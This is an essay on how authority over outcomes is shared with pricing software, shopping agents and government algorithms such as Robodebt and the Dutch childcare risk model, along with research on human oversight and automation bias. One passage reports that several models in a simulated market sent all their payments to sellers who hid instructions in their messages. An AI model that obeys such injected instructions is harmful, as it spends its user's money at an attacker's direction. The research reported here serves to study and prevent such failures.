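Competition law generally treats high prices as collusion only if there is an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, and Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Sellers who agree on a price break the law even if they use software to maintain it. In 2015 a seller of posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to doing this. But a firm may lawfully watch its competitors and choose a high price by itself, so when two pricing programs each do this, there is no agreement.

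Authorities have made more progress against shared pricing software. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using competing landlords' confidential data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict that use. Since January 2026, California has explicitly banned the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. In 2025, however, a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each merely licensed the same pricing software.

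These rules still largely don't cover separate agents that reach high prices independently. Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who warned firms in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was telling firms to understand their pricing software, but prosecutors would still need evidence of an agreement. A manager won't learn much by asking the model whether it will collude. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2024, it replied that it would not.

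### Agents that shop for people

A buyer's agent can search, negotiate and pay. Hadfield and Koh point out that it can help to bargain through someone less desperate for a deal, and that such a negotiator is easy to design in software. If both sides do this, their agents may hold out so long that they lose a deal that would have benefited both.

Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, to study how such agents interact. In experiments published in November 2025, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents to order food or hire tradespeople. Once a customer agent received a request, it had the lead through to payment. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared offers and paid.

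The best models made nearly optimal purchases when the search tool showed them suitable businesses. But all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Several models also sent all their payments to sellers who hid instructions in their messages, though Claude Sonnet 4 resisted this manipulation. These were models from 2025 in an artificial market, so the exact failure rates are already dated.

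Shopping agents' preference for the first offer would still matter in a real market, because sellers would learn to reply sooner instead of offering better service. The seller with the fastest software could then determine what the agent buys, even if the customer keeps the right to choose. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement, learned complementary ways to exploit shopping agents' biases.

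Payment mandates limit the damage an agent can do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed permissions. If the user is present, she signs a "cart mandate" for specific items at a specific price, so she has the lead at purchase. If she is away, she signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, such as "running shoes, size 6, under £120, by Friday", and the agent can buy when it finds a match. A payment system that checks the mandate can block a £300 pair, but it can't assess the quality of a £115 pair. The intent mandate works like a pre-trade limit, since the user sets the boundary and the agent has the lead within it.

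Contract law determines whether the user must pay for an agent's purchase. Software is not a legal person and can't be a party to the contract, so the answer depends on whose act the purchase was. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Federal law also requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind. Someone who tells an agent to buy shoes under £120 will therefore usually be bound by a £115 purchase she never saw, even if she dislikes the shoes.

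The law is less certain when an agent buys something outside its instructions. Under the United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting, which countries may choose to adopt, the other party may not rely on an agent's action if that party knew or should have known that the user couldn't reasonably have expected it. A shop that had seen the £120 limit would therefore have a weak claim to £300. If the shop had seen no limit, its claim would be stronger, and the user might have to try to recover her money from whoever supplied the agent.

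Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to language-model agents, but Singapore's highest court has ruled on simpler programs. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused programs to trade ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day. No person had chosen those prices, but in 2020 the court held that the contracts were valid and Quoine had no right to reverse the trades. Because the programs only followed their instructions, the majority examined what the programmer had known and intended when writing them, and found no intention to exploit a mistake.

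## How is the lead shared in government?

A customer who dislikes how a shop's refund agent treated her can shop elsewhere, but someone on unemployment benefit has only one benefits office. The office also has less freedom than a shop, which can settle refunds by any rule of thumb it likes. Officials have only the powers that the law gives them, and they generally have to give reasons that a court can check. So even if a benefits office gives software the lead, it must reach the result the statute requires and be able to explain it.

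Two of the best-documented failures come from Australia and the Netherlands. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied fixed rules to tax records, and the Dutch tax office used a statistical model to choose which applications to check. Neither involved a modern AI agent.

### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services compared the income people declared with the annual figures employers gave the tax office, and followed up the largest mismatches, about 20,000 a year, by hand. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to supply exact pay details.

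Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, removed most of this work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. When the system found a mismatch, the person received a letter telling them to explain it online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had stated, often a whole year. Wherever the average was more than the person could earn before their benefit was reduced, the software treated them as overpaid and raised a debt. The department could then add a 10% penalty.

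Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

The department had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Robodebt made it the default, so recipients now had to show that they didn't owe a debt, whereas previously an officer had to establish that they did. They could need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department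 could have expected averaging to settle most cases. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year. The software led on each file unless the recipient could produce evidence to stop it. Officials and ministers still made every decision about the scheme as a whole, and they had several good reasons to end it.

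| When | What officials learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warn that averaging may not be consistent with the law. | The 2015 proposal to Cabinet omits averaging and says that no new legislation is needed. |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reports wrong debts and a young man's suicide. | The department pauses the online system in January, and resumes after the Ombudsman's report in April. |
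| During the scheme | Members of a review tribunal cancel individual debts because averaging alone can't prove them. | The department corrects those cases and continues averaging in the others. |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors say in a draft advice that averaging is not permissible. | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, responding to a recipient's court case, advises that averaging alone can't establish a debt. | On 19 November the minister announces that the department will stop raising debts this way. |

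So people controlled the scheme throughout, in the sense that they could stop it. But the Cabinet and the Ombudsman relied on what the departments told them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by four others and referred nobody for prosecution, because it had too little admissible evidence to prove an offence. These officials had much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because they had information that the people above them lacked.

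The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. More people received notices than refunds because only those who had already paid something could get a refund.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, software only chose which childcare allowance applications to check, and officials decided what happened next. About 583,000 households received the allowance, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes a self-learning model that the tax office had trained on correct and incorrect applications. The model used several dozen indicators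 to pick out suspect applications. Officials then checked these by hand, sometimes asking the parents for more documents.

The tax office used the model from April 2013 to July 2020. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* reports that the model also gave high risk scores to people with low incomes.

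If an official found an error, such as a parent not having paid her full contribution to the childcare costs, the office could set her allowance to zero and reclaim everything. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €200 short on her contribution would then owe €10,000. If the office also judged her grossly negligent, she could not get a personal repayment plan and had to pay in 24 equal monthly instalments, about €417 each in this case. The law had no hardship clause. The government's legal advisers had recommended one in 2004, but the cabinet had in effect replied that the benefits department should "operate like a machine".

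A person checked each application the model selected, but the checks did little to protect parents. Officials had few legal grounds for leniency, and their department had a financial incentive to find mistakes. It received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered that sum every year by cutting incorrect payments.

It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the model. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents whose childcare provider they suspected of fraud, before investigating any of them individually, which didn't require a risk score. The terms of the 2020 inquiry also excluded risk profiles. The affair is strong evidence that a human check can fail when the rules and the budget both favour accepting the model's flags, but weaker evidence about how often those flags were wrong.

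The number of victims is also in dispute. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. But in June 2026 sources told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

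As in Australia, the correction came largely from outside the department. The National Ombudsman reported on one group of families in August 2017, but the responsible minister at first treated the case as isolated. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, ended the "all or nothing" repayments it had upheld for years. The risk model ran for another nine months. The data protection authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

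A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed parliament, the government and the courts, and warned that the underlying patterns persist. It is still uncertain whether the tax office's software is legal. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) quotes a headline saying that the data protection authority considers more than 50 of the tax office's algorithms illegal. The tax office calls this exaggerated, because the authority wrote only that it "questions" whether they comply.

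### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation easily avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends.

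The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. As Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts, a man whose loan application had failed because of his score asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated it and to erase data about him. SCHUFA told him the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU court whether that was right.

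The EU court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automatic, so the remaining question was whether the score had a significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that lenders relied on the score so strongly that a low one led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the EU ruling depends on this finding. The EU court concluded that producing such a score is an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

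Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' concern that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would create "a risk of circumventing" Article 22. The applicant has a right to information about the logic behind an automated decision, but the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency does know, but it would have no duty to explain if its score were only preparation for someone else's decision. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

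This is close to a legal test of real authority. The lender had the formal authority to grant or refuse the loan, but the court considered what determined the outcome. A score can have real authority over refusals and much less over approvals if a low score nearly always leads to a refusal but a high one only leads to further checks.

The proportion of cases that follow the score does not by itself show whether the score influences decisions. Suppose a lender's staff assess each application before they see the score, and refuse 95% of low-scoring applicants for reasons of their own. The outcomes would match the score almost as often as if the staff had copied it. An auditor could test whether the score influences staff by hiding it in a random sample of applications. If staff approved many more low-scoring applicants in that sample than when they could see the score, the score was affecting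 their decisions.

Later rulings have begun to develop the test. In December 2023 Austria's highest administrative court applied it to software that the public employment service had planned to use to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish how far the estimate would determine what the service's advisers did. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU court considered the case of a woman who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automatic credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. But the court did not give applicants an automatic right to see trade secrets. A regulator or judge has to weigh the protection of those secrets against the person's right to know.

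It is less clear whether Article 22 covers software that only chooses whom to investigate. In March 2024 the Dutch government's lawyers advised that it probably could. The government then asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, for guidance, which it gave in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the answer would largely depend on how being selected affects a person. A check that takes an official ten minutes may have no significant effect, but one that stops a family's childcare payments for months plainly does, whatever the official decides.

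### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a program called Diella as the world's first AI minister. Diella had started earlier that year as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption. The government gave no details of how people would oversee it.

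Rama has also described a much smaller role for Diella. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, drawing on El País, quotes him as saying that the government uses Diella to process data quickly and does not delegate final decisions to it. If so, Diella has an advisory role despite its minister's title, and an official still signs the contract. The presidential decree of September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so formal authority remained with him.

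Rama argues that Diella, as software, can't be swayed by friendship or fear of reprisals, which matters in what he calls a country of cousins. That is an advantage over an official whose relative is bidding. But people still write the tender requirements, choose the data and maintain the system. If someone drafts a requirement that only one company can meet, that company will win the contract even if the evaluator can't be bribed.

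Prosecutors soon placed the director and deputy director of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest, in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. These are accusations, and they don't show that anyone manipulated Diella itself. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) goes further and calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for embezzlement.

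The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, has also sued the government. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* reports her claim that her contract covered only the e-Albania assistant and ended on 31 December 2025. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). In September 2026 Rama announced a national AI programme with compulsory training for officials, according to Albanian Insider Agency's *RAMA SHPALL PLANIN PËR AI* (2026). A year after the appointment, public evidence of what Diella does still comes largely from Rama's own conflicting statements.

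### Agents in other government offices

Other governments have given agents more modest jobs. In November 2025 the US tax agency, the IRS, was introducing agents from the software company Salesforce in several offices, including the one that handles taxpayers' appeals, after losing about a quarter of its staff. Salesforce said the agents were not authorised to make final decisions or pay out money.

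In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that all its employees could choose to use agents for multi-step work, such as reviewing products before they go on sale and planning inspections. The agency reported that over 70% of staff had used Elsa, an assistant it had launched in May, but this is little evidence of how widely they used the agents.

Britain's plans were at an earlier stage. In January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic would help it build and pilot an agent for GOV.UK, the state's main website. The agent would first guide people looking for work, and pointing someone to a training course is a much smaller role than deciding whether they get a benefit.

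Most official figures on time saved come from assistants that act only when asked. In a British trial with 20,000 civil servants, users of Microsoft's Copilot reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A smaller evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. People kept the lead in both studies, and an agent that handles whole cases could save much more time or create more checking.

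### What agents could improve, and what they could repeat

The best argument for agents in government is that they could do the investigation Robodebt skipped. In the old reviews, an officer read the file and asked the employer for details, which made the reviews accurate but so slow that the department completed few of them. Robodebt was faster because it left this work out. An agent that can read payslips, write to employers and work out income fortnight by fortnight might investigate far more cases than officers could. The department could then take back the burden of proof and still reduce its backlog. Agents could also treat similar claims more consistently than hundreds of tired officials do.

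But an agent that applies rules consistently also repeats its mistakes across cases, as copies of one agent do in a firm. At Robodebt's pace of 20,000 notices a week, an agent that misread a rule could affect thousands of people before anyone caught the error. Savings targets would make the mistake more likely to continue, because the money it brought in would look like success until someone challenged it.

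Language-model agents also make it harder to give reasons. The Royal Commission recommended a clear route to review, plain-language explanations of any automated process, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. An expert can quickly see what is wrong with dividing a year's pay by 26. A language model has no comparable formula to inspect, and its explanation of a refusal may be fluent but fail to describe what produced it. A government that relied on such explanations could struggle to meet the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires an explanation of the principles actually applied.

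Some laws restrict which decisions software may make. Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automatic decisions only where another law permits them and an official would have no discretion. Software could issue a tax bill calculated from undisputed figures, but it could not decide whether a parent was grossly negligent.

A government could also set the limit according to who would be harmed by a mistake. An agent might approve a straightforward claim by itself but pass any refusal or debt to an official with time to investigate, because a wrong debt can ruin a family, whereas a wrong approval costs the state some money. Wrong approvals can still lead to harm, as the Dutch case shows. In its early years the benefits department paid first and checked later, and in 2013 the press revealed that a gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare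 benefits. The political reaction led to harsh checks. If an agent could only approve claims, people would still need to examine a random sample of its approvals to catch fraud before it grew large enough to make ministers demand a crackdown.

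## Can the person formally in charge still control the outcome?

An official who must approve every benefit refusal has the right to stop a wrong one. But she has control only if she notices that something is wrong, understands it well enough to know what to do, and has the time and a working means to do it. Even then, her control makes no difference unless she is willing to act.

One missing condition is enough for a wrong decision to go through. Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected the router before trading began, but nobody recognised 97 e-mails as a warning. In the last seconds of the 2010 crash, people had no time to act; trading halts are meant to give them that time. Robodebt's officials had years to stop the scheme and the power to do so, but kept it running. If the five conditions were independent and each held in 90% of cases, all five would hold in only 59%. In practice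 they are linked, since someone short of time also notices and understands less.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. It rules out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, so a person lacks it if boredom makes their mind wander while they watch a fleet of driverless cars. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may be able to influence intentions too, by making the work motivating and satisfying.

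### The operator who gets only the hard cases

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why these conditions are hard to meet once a machine does most of the work. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, who had to watch the machine and take over when something went wrong.

Skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long period of only monitoring the process, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner when a fault occurs and requires more skill than usual.

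She also needs a picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to form. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one. Someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

Operators also struggle to stay attentive. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The machine may also compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until the fault is beyond control.

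When an agent settles all the ordinary claims at the refund desk, the clerk sees only the disputed ones. She gradually loses her sense of what an ordinary claim looks like, and a new clerk never acquires it. Bainbridge had the same worry about industrial plants, where operators had learned the job by hand but their successors would not.

But a refund desk is easier to stop than an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and a shop can hold payments while the clerk reads the file. A pause doesn't restore lost skill, so she also suggested a short period of manual work in each shift, or practice on a simulator. For example, the clerk could settle every twentieth ordinary claim herself. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge drew on studies of industrial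 plants and earlier experiments, so her figure of 15 to 30 minutes doesn't tell us how long an office worker needs.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about language models that audit software, summarises the research on this bias in people and distinguishes two kinds of error. A clerk makes an error of commission if she follows the agent's recommendation to refund a mug the shop never sold, and an error of omission if she misses a false claim because the agent raised no alert.

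*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a study of London police using live facial recognition. Officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Other research reviewed in the paper found that this bias toward trusting the computer persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify its output.

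Explanations from the AI can make people rely on it more, although they reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but then they have to do the whole job themselves and the agent saves them little time.

AI assistance can also make people worse at finding the AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge nearly 4,000 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer among three people as the human judgement. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. When Sonnet offered them up to three possible answers with short reasons, this fell to 20.6%. On items the model got right,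 people's accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points, so the loss didn't show in their overall accuracy, which hardly changed.

People recognised 89.7% of one set of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with a second kind of assistance from another model. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the results don't prove that the assistance caused the decline. The participants were online workers, and trained reviewers might defer less. Still, a firm that measured only overall accuracy could miss a decline in the corrections that reviewers are there to make.

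### How many errors one reviewer can find

Even an alert reviewer can run out of time. Suppose a company's agents take 400 actions a day and 2% of them, or eight, are wrong. A check takes two minutes, so one reviewer working eight hours without a break can check 240 actions. If she picks them at random, they will include 4.8 of the eight errors on average, and if she catches 70% of those, she finds about 3.4. More than half the errors go through, even though the company can truthfully say that a person reviews its agents' work all day.

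The table shows how other arrangements would change the result. All the figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Errors found |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, two-minute checks, 240 actions at random | 3.4 of 8 |
| Two reviewers, two-minute checks on all 400 | 5.6 of 8 |
| One reviewer, one-minute checks on all 400, catching 40% | 3.2 of 8 |
| One reviewer checks the 240 riskiest actions, which contain 90% of the errors | 5.0 of 8 |
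| One reviewer, but the agents take 800 actions | 3.4 of 16 |

Checking everything faster would help only if the reviewer still caught more than 42% of the errors. Choosing the riskiest actions to check helps nearly as much as hiring a second reviewer, but she has to know which ones are risky. If the agents double their output and she does the same amount of work, she finds the same number of errors, but only a fifth of the total. The software company that He and colleagues studied faced this problem when pull requests grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers.

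A reviewer also makes mistakes. If she wrongly rejects 5% of the correct actions she checks, she will block about 12 of them a day while catching 3.4 errors. This may be worthwhile if an error means billing someone for a debt they don't owe, but a waste of time if it means an unnecessary £15 refund. If the agents act before she checks, she can't stop the errors she finds and can only try to reverse the damage.

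A reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of how well she checks an agent's work unless one also knows how often the agent is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says that a 99% approval rate probably indicates a rubber stamp. But if 98% of an agent's actions are correct, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of all actions, while one who catches only 70% of the errors and rejects nothing else will approve 98.6%. The rate at which experienced users interrupt an agent is also hard to interpret without knowing its error rate.

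A better test is to put some known errors among the actions the reviewer checks and count how many the reviewer rejects. The company should make sure these errors can't take effect. It should also use them sparingly, since Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a machine if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

### Are people and AI better together?

If people and AI make different mistakes, a group of both could do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

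The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$).

The average conceals a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI ($g = -0.54$). One study in the review used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in both of these:

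| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In over 95% of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who are worse at the task may overrule the AI when its advice is right.

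Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text or images ($g = 0.19$), than at choosing among fixed options ($g = -0.27$). This difference was statistically significant, but the gain for creation alone was not, because only 34 results concerned such tasks.

Newer evidence is broadly similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers experiments with generative AI, and almost none of its 420 papers appeared in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. It is lower than the 2024 figure, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it is not good evidence of a decline.

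Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may not be why, since the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Choosing between a person's answer and the AI's is difficult even when both are available. In Shi and colleagues' study, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so always choosing the right answer would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78%. But the automatic selection methods tested in the study scored, on average, 0.3 points below the better single source. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points over AI alone, with people correcting the AI on at most 8.9% of items.

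These results count against having a person approve everything, especially as AI gets better than people at more tasks. They are weaker evidence against oversight as a whole, because most measure average performance, while a reviewer may be there to prevent a single disastrous payment. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth employing if she reliably stops the worst errors, but a firm would have to test whether she does.

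### When a rule about oversight makes things worse

Green argues that requiring a person to oversee software can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents, mostly laws and proposed laws, that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as the GDPR does, while others call for official discretion or "meaningful" oversight. Green finds that most research suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies rely on. As a result, the policies make flawed systems seem safe enough to adopt, and they can shift blame to staff with little power over those systems.

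In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, one of Green's examples, Wisconsin's highest court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a program that assesses the risk of reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. The court recognised that relying on COMPAS was dangerous. But Green cites evidence that US judges often override such programs in harmful ways, by detaining people the software would release and by treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. He argues that if officials often need to overrule an algorithm, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

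Sterz and colleagues accept that people often fail at oversight, but think better design can help. They cite cases in which operators found a machine's errors. They also describe a method in which software produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The software decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For some tasks, this made decisions more accurate.

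But a shortlist doesn't always help, because people can miss the correct answer on it. In two of Shi and colleagues' datasets, when the model's first choice was wrong but another answer on its list was correct, people who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11% and 16% of the time. These lists had no guaranteed probability of including the correct answer, so this was not a test of the method Sterz and colleagues describe.

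Green's broadest claim, that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, is too strong. He himself cites a study of a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The bird experiment also shows that people can improve on an AI when they are good at the task. His narrower claim, that requiring a person to be involved doesn't ensure useful oversight, is much better supported. In the Dutch benefits affair, officials checked every application the model selected, but the rules and the budget gave them little reason to be lenient.

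Green would instead require agencies to justify in writing why they need an algorithm and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. Agencies could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed this justification and a democratic process had approved it. This would help where nobody has tested a system's human reviewers, but it depends on agencies giving honest information. Robodebt's proposal to Cabinet left out income averaging, the part that made the scheme unlawful. Publishing the proposal might have exposed the omission sooner, although officials could also have misled the public.

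Green's proposal is compatible with better design. Before an agency adopts a system, a government could require it to show how many known errors its reviewers catch at the speed they would have to work.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, but a shop's refund agent would probably not be covered.

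The people overseeing a system must, as appropriate to that system, be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system safely. The Article names automation bias and requires systems to be designed so that these people can stay aware of it. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

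These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

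Article 14 deals fairly well with noticing, understanding and being able to act. It covers time and willingness much less, and sets no limit on how many decisions one person may review. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But a trained reviewer with authority to stop any of the 400 actions would still have time to check only 240.

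Being aware of automation bias may not help reviewers much, since the bias can persist after training. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases the reviewer gets and what happens if she falls behind.

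### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers think control doesn't require a person to watch each action. The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in debates about autonomous weapons but had no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed two conditions for it.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. Suppose a shop wants to refund customers whose goods arrived broken. An agent tracks the shop's reason if it refunds a customer because the photograph shows a broken mug from the right order, but not if it refunds whoever complains most angrily, even if most angry customers did receive broken mugs. The shop could test this by changing the tone of a complaint but not the facts, to see whether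 the decision changes.

*Tracing* means the outcome must be traceable to at least one person, involved in designing or using the system, who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A clerk who approves payments without any idea how the agent reaches its recommendations doesn't meet this condition. An engineer who understands the agent's limits and accepts responsibility for its effects might, even if she never sees a claim.

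Robodebt failed the tracking condition. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the software used a yearly average. Officials could have stopped the scheme at any time, but that power did not make it respond to the facts that mattered in each file. Similarly, a reviewer could find all eight errors without making the agents themselves respond to the right reasons.

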